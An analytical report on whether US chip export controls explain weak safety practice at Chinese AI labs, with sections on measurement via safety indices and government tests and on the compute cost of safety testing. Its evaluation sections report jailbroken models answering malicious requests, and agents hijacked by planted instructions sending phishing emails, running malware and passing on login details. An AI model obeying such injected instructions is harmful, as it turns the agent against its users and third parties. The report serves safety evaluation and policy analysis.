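# Separating chip constraints from other causes of weak safety practice at Chinese AI labs

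## The claim that chip shortages weaken safety practice, and its rivals

Safety practice is what an AI developer does to find, reduce and disclose the dangers of its models. It includes testing, published policies, outside review, and safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Chinese developers do less of this than the leading American ones on most published measures. The podcaster Nathan Labenz reports in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that Concordia AI in China and FAR.AI in the United States both rank models from OpenAI and Anthropic as the best protected.

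Chinese developers also have far less compute (the processing capacity for training, testing and running AI models), partly because the United States restricts the supply of advanced AI chips to China. Some people in the Chinese labs think this shortage explains the labs' weak safety practice. If they are wrong, the labs would test and disclose about as little even if they had all the chips they wanted.

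### The developers and the chip rules

Six companies matter most here. Two are large platform businesses: ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Alibaba, whose Qwen models have users around the world, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Both run their own data centres and rent capacity to others. The other four are younger and narrower. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) describes their businesses using hiring pages and financial reports. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, and it seeks business from government bodies and state-owned firms. MiniMax earns most of its revenue from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie, and 73% of its 2025 revenue came from outside China. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, hires more for marketing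 than for sales to businesses. DeepSeek had one sales job among its 47 postings. It is backed by the investment firm High-Flyer and now partly owned by the state, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

US export controls ban or require a licence for the supply of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the chip rules use performance thresholds. The equipment rules cover the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines made by the Dutch firm ASML. For years the controls left a large gap, because Chinese labs that could not import top Nvidia chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds write in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* that a rule of November 2026 closes that gap and also tightens Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories.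 The US has also loosened some rules, by licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. So the chip constraint differs from year to year and from lab to lab. It is the part of a lab's compute shortfall that the controls cause, and excludes any shortfall caused by a lack of money or customers.

### From fewer chips to less testing

The claim is that export controls reduce the compute a lab can get, and that the lab uses what it has first to train its next model and serve paying users, leaving whatever remains for safety work.

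Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, heard this argument from several people at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to Graylin and colleagues, they said that the restrictions leave labs with fewer resources for testing and evaluation, which makes the labs more likely to cut corners. Some added that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more compute. The sources are anonymous and would gain from the policy they recommend. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was to remove Chinese firms from US sanctions and export-control lists. The sources could still be right, since people at a lab should know what it drops when chips run short. But Graylin gives no example of a test that a lab skipped because it lacked chips.

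Good evidence supports the first link, from controls to compute. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* includes an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. David Feith, who defends the controls in a piece for the Hudson Institute, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the main objection, that labs adapt to limited hardware with more efficient algorithms and model designs, and that the limits do not really inhibit them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* takes a middle position, that the chip rules have not kept Chinese labs from building highly competitive models but may make it harder to run those models at scale. This is enough for the safety claim, which needs only that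 chips be scarce inside the lab, as they can be even when the lab has an excellent model.

The second link is how a lab responds to a shortage. Graylin and colleagues found that foreign demand for inference (the running of finished models) now drives Chinese labs' growth, so a chip that serves users abroad earns money immediately. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that speakers on a panel of Chinese AI leaders said American firms' large private clusters let them run several lines of research in parallel. A lab with less compute would plausibly give up secondary research such as safety. But a lab can also respond to a shortage by slowing down. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI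 model development* (2026). A slower schedule might even leave more time to test each model.

The third link, from scarce compute to less safety work, looks the weakest, because testing may not need much compute. Scott Alexander roughly estimates the cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, have annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do similar work and at least $25 billion to train a future flagship model, so testing would cost about a thousandth as much as training. People at AI labs told him that most of the burden would come from things like complexity and personnel instead. If that is also true in China, more chips would not remove the main obstacle to safety work.

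Alexander's calculation, however, assumes an American budget. The same $25 million would be a tenth of the cost of a $250 million training run, a significant expense for a lab that trains cheaply. Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of the Shanghai report, also stresses that serious evaluation takes more than sending prompts to a public service. He says evaluators need training infrastructure, intermediate versions of the model and the systems that run it, and some of that competes for chips.

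Defenders of the controls mostly argue about the risk to the world as a whole, rather than about safety practice at Chinese labs. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that the spread of powerful AI raises existential risk and that controls slow the spread. According to Rhodium Group's summary, Anthropic and other supporters of tight controls make the related argument that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to call for speed limits, the United States can risk slowing down only if China slows down too. Both arguments could be right even if every Chinese lab tests less because of the controls, so they don't refute the people Graylin met. The Silicon Ranch essay also replies more directly that Chinese companies can take safety measures on their own and have reasons to do so.

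### The rival explanations

At least four other things could produce weak safety practice without any help from chip rules.

- **Open-weight business models.** An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, so a lab that releases its models this way cannot keep its own filters around every copy and may see less point in building them.
- **Release pressure.** Startups that are racing to catch up may skip tests to save time, and Labenz suspects that some also reason that American labs have already released models just as capable without disaster.
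- **Regulatory priorities.** Chinese regulators look mainly at information security and at whether generated content obeys state rules, so labs put their effort there.
- **Culture and talent.** Labs may treat safety as a matter of compliance and the writing of standards as the government's job, and they may lack experienced people to do more.

All four rival explanations could be true together, along with the chip claim. Graylin's account includes some of these rivals. The labs whose staff blamed the chip rules generally treat safety as an obligation to the regulator, whose rules they already find burdensome. A lab with that attitude might well use extra chips for training rather than safety work.

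American labs give another reason to doubt the claim. Labenz argues in The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost by themselves, and that much of the reported gap with Chinese labs would disappear without them. Yet the other American developers face no export controls. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of leading American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes lack numerical thresholds and truly independent audits. Plentiful chips are evidently not enough to produce good safety practice, although a shortage might still make poor practice worse.

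### Counterfactual, confounder, mediator

Suppose Moonshot releases a strong open-weight model and publishes few safety tests with it. Whether the chip rules caused the omission depends on what Moonshot would have published under different chip rules but with the same founders, investors and regulators. Nobody can observe this *counterfactual*, so any study has to use a substitute, such as Moonshot in an earlier year or another lab with more chips.

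Comparing Alibaba, which has its own data centres, with the startups would not isolate the effect of chips, because Alibaba is also a large, established company. Labenz's impression is that such companies do more safety work than the startups. He could not pin down why, but they may have more to lose, more money or more settled habits. Size therefore affects both a lab's access to chips and its safety practice, making it a *confounder*, a factor that can create a misleading link between the two. Chinese labs with more chips could do more testing even if the chips had no effect on it.

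Open release may be a *mediator*, a step through which a cause works. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that tighter limits may have raised the value of models that people can run and adapt for themselves. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a China that is partly constrained by the controls and has organised itself around open development and fast deployment. If the chip shortage pushed Moonshot towards open release, and open release weakened its safeguards, then the shortage indirectly weakened them. An analyst who compared Moonshot only with other open-weight labs would miss that part of the effect. But Graylin thinks the labs' reasons for openness are more commercial than political. To the extent that those reasons have nothing to do with chips, open release is a rival cause,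 and the analyst should hold it fixed.

In words, the causal diagram has these paths:

- Export controls → less compute → less compute for safety work → weaker safety practice. This is the claim itself.
- Less compute → open release → weaker safeguards.
- Less compute → engineers' time spent on adapting models to Chinese chips → less staff time for everything else, perhaps including safety. (Graylin counts this engineering time among the main costs of the controls.)
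- Company size and money → more compute, and separately → stronger safety practice.
- Release pressure, regulation, culture and talent → safety practice, with no need of chips.
- Export controls → hostility, lost scientific contact and the drive for self-reliance → safety practice, again without passing through a lab's supply of compute.

### Less compute, or the controls as a policy

Because of the last of those paths, how having less compute affects a lab's safety practice is a separate question from how the controls affect it through every route. People often merge the two questions.

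A little notation helps. Write *S*(*c*, *p*) for the safety practice of a lab that has compute *c* under policy *p*. The effect of less compute, with the controls in force, is

*S*(low, controls) − *S*(high, controls).

The effect of the whole policy is

*S*(low, controls) − *S*(high, no controls).

The second quantity equals the first plus *S*(high, controls) − *S*(high, no controls), which is the policy's effect on a lab that never runs short of compute, even under controls. A Chinese lab can come close to this position by renting plenty of Nvidia chips overseas, and Triolo mentions an allegation that Moonshot did this in Southeast Asia.

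Apart from causing chip shortages, the most familiar way export controls could weaken safety practice is by provoking hostility. Zilan Qian argues that calling the controls "AI safety" hurts the cause of safety in China. On this view, an antagonised China will be less willing to adopt safety practices that the West recommends. The Silicon Ranch essay, a reply to Qian, concedes that containment hampers engagement somewhat, but notes that different institutions usually handle containment and engagement, and that some engagement on safety frameworks has succeeded while the controls were in force. Labenz heard in China that some people there see AI safety as a Western scheme to slow the country down, though he met nobody who seemed to believe it.

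A related worry is that chip controls reduce scientific contact. The Tsinghua scholar Xiao Qian warns in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development worldwide. Contact has not stopped. China launched a self-described counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes in February 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), more than two years after the first of the current chip rules. It is unknown how much more contact there would have been without the controls.

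Export controls may also encourage secrecy. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) raises the possibility that the controls led Chinese owners to reveal less about their machines, especially if the machines contained smuggled chips. If labs became similarly cautious about what they publish on their models, they could disclose less while testing just as much.

The effect of the drive for self-reliance on safety practice is harder to trace. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) describes a loop. Controls make foreign chips scarce, so firms turn to domestic compute that the state subsidises. One Beijing development zone, for example, refunds 40% of computing costs on domestic chips and 30% on others. Dependence on this compute gives firms more reason to follow state priorities. They then seek new abilities wherever they can, including by distillation (training a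 model on a stronger model's outputs), which prompts Washington to tighten the controls again. Sun is writing about industrial policy, and the loop's effect on safety practice would depend on what the state wants. As long as regulators care mostly about content, dependence pulls labs' effort towards that. If Beijing came to demand tests for loss of control over AI systems, the same dependence could make Chinese labs safer.

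It is also unclear how much of the drive the controls caused. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the latest restrictions add to Beijing's incentive to develop its own advanced chips. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* rejects the idea that the controls backfired by speeding up China's chip industry. Kristy Loke, a third contributor to the Shanghai report, dates Beijing's rethink to 2018, when US sanctions hit the telecoms firm ZTE. The rethink therefore began well before the current chip rules, though it was still a response to American pressure.

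### Why the answer matters for chip policy

If a shortage of compute weakens safety practice, export controls do some harm that their defenders should weigh, and loosening them would improve safety somewhat. If the weakness has other causes, loosening the controls would not improve safety practice, and labs that do little testing would have more compute to build stronger models.

The Silicon Ranch essay suggests a compromise in which the United States stops selling chips to China but gives Chinese companies broad, monitored access to cloud compute. This would help if a lack of compute is what weakens safety practice, but it might do nothing if the cause is the hostility of US policy. The essay predicts that Chinese firms or the Chinese state would find the offer condescending.

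Lifting the controls would not simply undo their effects, either. Graylin judges that Chinese labs have built their adaptations into the way they work. A lab that learned to release models openly because chips were short may keep doing so when they are plentiful. The amount of compute at stake is large. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 the United States could have three to 17 times the compute available to Chinese firms, depending on US policy and how fast China's chip production grows.

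## How safety practice at Chinese labs is measured

Before anyone can explain why Chinese labs do less on safety, someone has to measure how much less they do, and "safety practice" is too broad to measure in one go. A lab can publish a good policy and ignore it, or test a model carefully and tell nobody. It helps to split the subject into four outcomes:

- published policies and reports, such as a framework that sets out which dangers would make the lab hold a model back;
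- testing before release, meaning the lab's own search for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards;
- how models behave under test, for example how often a model helps someone who asks for malware;
- outside review, in which people who do not work for the lab test its model or check its tests.

Outsiders learn about a lab's pre-release testing mostly from what the lab publishes, so a lab that tests carefully but publishes nothing looks the same as one that tests little. Anyone with access to a model can test its behaviour, but that behaviour depends on the model's capabilities as well as the developer's safety practice. A model that cannot write a working cyberattack will look harmless on that test whatever its developer did.

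### What the labs publish

The broadest comparison is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results, press reports and a 35-question survey. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew, using an absolute standard and their own weighting of the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0 points, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

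Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87, both a D-, and DeepSeek failed with 0.47. Among the American labs, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. France's Mistral came last with 0.33. The institute did not grade ByteDance, Moonshot or MiniMax, which are three of the six Chinese companies that matter most here.

The American labs average 1.78 and the Chinese labs 0.74, a gap of 1.04 points, or about one full grade. But the American labs' own scores span two full grades. Nathan Labenz suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic account for the higher American average, and on these figures he is about half right. Excluding those two labs shrinks the gap to 0.59 points, and excluding Google DeepMind as well shrinks it to 0.25.

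The gap also varies widely by domain. The last column of this table shows the American average minus the Chinese average, after converting the letter grades back into points. The differences are approximate because each letter covers a range of scores.

| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Five American labs, best to worst | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+, C+, C+, D+, D- | 1.8 |
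| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B-, C+, C, C-, D | 1.5 |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B, C, C-, D+, F | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+, B-, B-, D+, D | 1.3 |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+, D+, D, F, F | 0.7 |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B-, C, C, D-, F | 0.1 |

The gap is widest in risk assessment, where the reviewers found little from the Chinese labs to assess. That domain covers both a lab's own tests and outside testing, so its grade combines two of the four outcomes. The gap almost disappears in the current harms domain, which includes benchmark scores for model behaviour. This may not reflect equal safeguards, because the reviewers also marked companies down for lawsuits and public scandals, and most of those they cited involved American products.

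All five American labs in the Index have published a safety framework, but none of the three Chinese labs has. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published such a policy by 2025, none of them Chinese. Many of the existing frameworks are weak, however. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a company that adopted every leading practice found among twelve developers would score 54%, while the current median is about 18%. The gap can also narrow if American labs weaken their commitments. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes how the four highest-scoring labs, all American, weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

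### How the models behave

The best-known figures on Chinese models' behaviour come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

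One test used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model drops its refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Another test planted instructions meant to hijack the models while they carried out tasks as agents in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than those running on American frontier models. Some sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details.

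CAISI has since tested models from Moonshot and Z.ai and a newer one from DeepSeek, but it has not run the same safety tests each time.

| Report | Chinese model | Safety-related tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Jailbreaks, hijacking, agreement with Communist Party narratives |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Agreement with Party narratives only, with an enlarged set of questions |
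| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | None; abilities and cost only |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Jailbreaks, hijacking, refusals in cyber and biology |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Whether safeguards stopped cyberattack work |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results for the model's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 clearly malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw) step by step. It complied with sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, but it resisted automated attacks that adapt to the model for less time than the closed American models did.

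*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 also did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network when testers asked. K3 completed an average of 17 of the network attack's 32 steps, and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models to see their full abilities, so the assessment contains no American refusal rate to compare with K3's. It is good evidence that K3's safeguards were weak, but it shows almost nothing about how much weaker they were than American ones.

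Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that researches and advises on AI safety, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that provides a check on the American government's tests. The platform opened in late 2025 with models from 15 Chinese and Western developers. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, and gives each model a capability score, a safety score and a risk index that combines the two.

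In the first round, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. The indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early for cyber, biological and chemical risk, then fell. When Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families stayed above 80 out of 100 across all its tests. Concordia is Chinese and chose its own benchmarks, so it is hard to attribute the two leading American labs' lead to American bias.

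In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold.

The combined index is a poor outcome measure for a study of chip constraints. If export controls hold back a lab's models, its capability scores fall behind, which lowers its risk index and can make the lab appear safer even though its safeguards are no better. Concordia's separate safety score avoids this problem.

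### Outside review and private testing

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in November 2026, added a real case of outside review to the evidence. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, and Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on them. If "0813" is a date, as such suffixes usually are in DeepSeek's model names, the assessment appeared three months after that version of the model, so it is probably not a case of review published before release.

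The Future of Life Institute notes that the American developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind also pay outside testers, as DeepSeek does, and that almost no company in its Index obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

Chinese labs may also undergo testing that Western scorers cannot credit to them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tests models for safety. In February 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, it added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to a benchmark that had covered content, adversarial attacks and applications. But CAICT does not always name the models it tests, so some results cannot be tied to a particular lab. For example, *ChinAI #351* quotes its finding that harmful output from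 "a domestic reasoning large model" rose by 200% under attack.

### Errors that a causal study would inherit

A safety score can be useful for ranking companies and still mislead readers about the effect of chip limits. Random error mostly makes an effect harder to find. Error is more dangerous when it changes with the chip rules, or when it affects Chinese labs but not American ones.

A low score can reflect undisclosed work as well as weak practice. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell the two apart, since companies control what they disclose. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, while Z.ai did. Answering is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so a lab that doesn't answer loses credit both for that and for any work it did not report. Unfinished work also receives little credit. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025),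 Z.ai had indicated by December 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, but seven months later it received an F for existential safety.

If export controls make labs more secretive, the labs' Index scores would fall after each new restriction, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the labs had cut their testing because they lacked chips.

Some criteria also fit American and European institutions better than Chinese ones. The Index gives credit for public whistleblowing policies, for reporting under a G7 process (China is not in the G7) and for signing the EU's code of practice. To compensate, the institute gives its reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. If the mismatch stays the same from one edition to the next, it does not affect comparisons of a Chinese lab with itself over time,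 but it still affects comparisons with American labs.

The correction causes a different problem because it mixes regulation into the safety ratings. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the labs' own leadership on safety. Regulation is also one of the rival explanations for weak practice, so a study that uses these ratings can't easily compare the effects of regulation and chip constraints.

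A model's behaviour in tests can depend on the language of the prompts. When CAISI questioned Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive subjects, the model agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. This reflects censorship under Chinese content rules, not protection against cyberattacks or weapons, but it shows that trained behaviour can differ sharply between languages. If a lab trained its model's refusals mainly on Chinese requests, its safeguards could work better in Chinese than in English. CAISI's account of the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests mentions no Chinese prompts, so it doesn't show whether this is true of Z.ai's safeguards.

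CAISI's tests also compared Chinese models with American services. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without added filters. It reached the American models through their developers' services, and the developers' filters were on in the safeguard tests. CAISI warns that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results, above all on security and safeguards. The journalist Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the 2025 DeepSeek tests also used downloaded models.

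This is a reasonable test of misuse risk, because an attacker can also download the model and even strip out its trained refusals, but as a measure of the lab's effort it leaves out part of what the lab did. The contrast between 94% and 8% therefore reflects both how well DeepSeek trained its model to refuse and its decision to release the model for download. Comparing Chinese open-weight models with Western open-weight models would be a fairer test of refusal training.

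### When the scoring changes

Reviewers revise their scoring criteria, often for good reasons, but a revision can look like a change at the labs. Suppose the first edition of an index scores two labs, one in California and one in Beijing, from 0 to 4 on three items. Before the second edition, the US government tightens its chip rules and the reviewers add an item on whistleblowing policy. Even if neither lab changes its practices, the new item could change their scores, and readers could mistake that for an effect of the chip rules.

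| Item | California lab | Beijing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Safety report | 3 | 2 |
| Testing before release | 3 | 2 |
| Outside review | 3 | 2 |
| Average, first edition | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Whistleblowing policy (new) | 4 | 0 |
| Average, second edition | 3.25 | 1.5 |

An analyst might try a difference-in-differences estimate, which takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in an unaffected one. Here that gives

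(1.5 − 2.0) − (3.25 − 3.0) = −0.75.

The chip rules appear to have lowered the Beijing lab's average by three quarters of a grade, but the estimated effect is zero when only the three original items are counted. Subtracting the California lab's change would have removed the error if the new item had shifted both labs' averages equally, but an item that suits one country's institutions will shift them by different amounts.

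The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) uses seven indicators to grade companies on current harms. The July 2026 edition uses nine, because the institute added serious safety incidents and military use. Between the two editions, Alibaba Cloud's grade for current harms rose from D+ to C-, and DeepSeek's fell from D+ to D-. The letter grades do not show how much of either change came from the new indicators.

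Grades are hard to compare across editions even when the number of indicators stays the same. Governance had four indicators in both editions, yet Z.ai and DeepSeek each fell from D to F. The labs may have got worse, but the panel had also gained a member, and the experts are free to change how they weigh the indicators. They also disagreed about how to judge labs with almost no evidence. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported a whistleblower or a case of retaliation. Small shifts like these are enough to reorder the companies at the bottom of the table. Fortune (2025) lists Z.ai ahead of Meta, and DeepSeek ahead of Alibaba, in the December ranking, but both pairs had swapped places by July.

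Scores on tests of behaviour are also hard to compare over time. CAISI warns that its Kimi K2 censorship scores are not comparable with its earlier DeepSeek scores, because it had enlarged the set of questions. The severalfold rise in Concordia's risk indices coincided with version 2.0 of its platform, so users of the series need to know how much of the rise comes from the new version. Scores can vary even on a fixed benchmark. On 8 July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 exploit-building tasks. Two weeks later, CAISI and the British institute gave the same model 24% in a joint assessment.

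### What a usable measure would need

To study the effect of chip limits, an analyst needs to measure the same items at every date. For model behaviour, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer to this than the Index or the CAISI reports. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs its own benchmarks on each new release, keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data, and publishes the results for each test. In one test of 54 models, single attempts to extract help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a roughly fourfold difference between two closed American models. But the tracker doesn't cover policies or testing inside the labs.

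The analyst also needs a separate score for each practice. A chip shortage could plausibly reduce a lab's testing without affecting its whistleblowing policy, and an average would dilute or hide that effect. The Index gives no grades below the domain level, but someone could build separate scores from its published indicators and evidence.

The scores must also start before the rules changed. Washington introduced the first of the current chip rules in October 2022, and no measure described here goes back that far. The July 2026 Index is only the fourth edition. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reports that the summer 2025 edition covered seven companies, including DeepSeek and Z.ai but not Alibaba. CAISI's DeepSeek report and Concordia's platform both date from late 2025. These measures can provide a baseline for the November 2026 rule on chips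 rented abroad, but not for the controls as a whole.

Researchers can recover some of the missing history. They can test open-weight models from earlier years with today's questions and score old model reports against today's checklist. The filters on a lab's old online service are harder to recover because the company has usually replaced them. Information about a lab's unpublished tests survives only in its own files and its staff's memories.

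## Which safety practices need scarce chips

A chip shortage can directly weaken only those safety practices that use chips. Writing a whistleblower policy takes managers and lawyers but no chips, while a filter that checks every conversation uses compute for as long as the service runs. If the chip shortage is weakening safety practice at Chinese labs, the practices that use the most compute should suffer most.

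| Practice | Compute needed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers | Almost none | Managers and lawyers |
| Giving outside testers access | Almost none for an open-weight model, which testers can run on their own chips | Trust, and staff to answer questions |
| Asking the model a fixed set of questions | Little | People to write questions and grade answers |
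| Long tests of the model as an agent | More | Engineers to build simulated environments |
| Safety training | Part of the last stage of training | Examples and graders |
| Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) | Anything from very little to whole new training runs | Specialist researchers |
| Filtering every user request | A share of all serving compute, permanently | People to attack the filter and find its holes |

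### The arithmetic for DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek publishes enough figures to put numbers on the testing rows. Its models send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only some of their parameters, the "active" ones. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to correct it. So training V3 took about

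6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Running the finished model takes only the first two operations. Suppose a lab asks it 10,000 test questions, and each question and answer together come to 2,000 tokens. That makes 20 million tokens, and

2 × 37 billion × 20 million ≈ 1.5 × 10^18 operations.

The test therefore uses less than half a millionth of the compute that training used. The number of parameters cancels out of this comparison, which leaves a simple formula:

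test's share of training compute = test tokens ÷ (3 × training tokens).

The cost in money is just as small. V3's main training stage took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which DeepSeek prices at $2 an hour. At the same efficiency, the 10,000 questions would take about 1.2 chip-hours and cost $2.40. Chips usually run less efficiently when a model is answering questions than when it is being trained, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the questions would cost $24.

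Tests of agents cost more because an agent takes many steps and may use hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts used 2.5 billion tokens and cost about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. Some tests cost much more, and *EarlyEval* (2026) reports over $2,200 for a single pass of one software benchmark with the most expensive of three models. A lab may repeat such a test dozens of times while it develops a model. These benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but a test of whether an agent can attack a computer network uses compute in the same way.

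Simulated network attacks are among the tests that use the most compute. The Future of Life Institute lists two kinds for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had the model attack 15 simulated networks, with 16 attempts at each, and the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulations with limits of 50 million or 100 million tokens. A deliberately oversized test that combined the larger numbers, with 240 attempts of 100 million tokens each, would use 24 billion tokens.

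The next table applies the formula to V3 and two newer models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its main training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model, released in September 2026, that uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations.

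| Test | Tokens | Share of V3's training compute | Share of V4-Pro's | Share of V4.1-Flash's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 questions | 20 million | 0.45 millionths | 0.20 millionths | 0.15 millionths |
| As many agent attempts as Kapoor and colleagues ran | 2.5 billion | 56 millionths | 25 millionths | 19 millionths |
| 240 long network attacks | 24 billion | 540 millionths | 240 millionths | 180 millionths |

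Even the extravagant test takes only about 1/4,000 of V4-Pro's training compute. A lab could still struggle to run it if every chip were busy in the weeks before a release, but the interruption would be short. The test would take about 14,400 chip-hours on V3's figures, again assuming a tenth of training efficiency. The 2,048-chip cluster that DeepSeek used to train V3 could finish it in seven hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $29,000, or half a percent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gives as V3's training cost.

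These estimates leave out the extra computation for long conversations, which could considerably increase the compute needed for agent tests on an older model such as V3. DeepSeek has since removed most of this extra computation. On V4.1-Flash, lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. Testers also repeat questions to find abilities that appear only sometimes, and Meta allowed up to 30 attempts at each task in one cyberattack benchmark. Thirty attempts at all 10,000 questions would use six millionths of V4-Pro's training compute.

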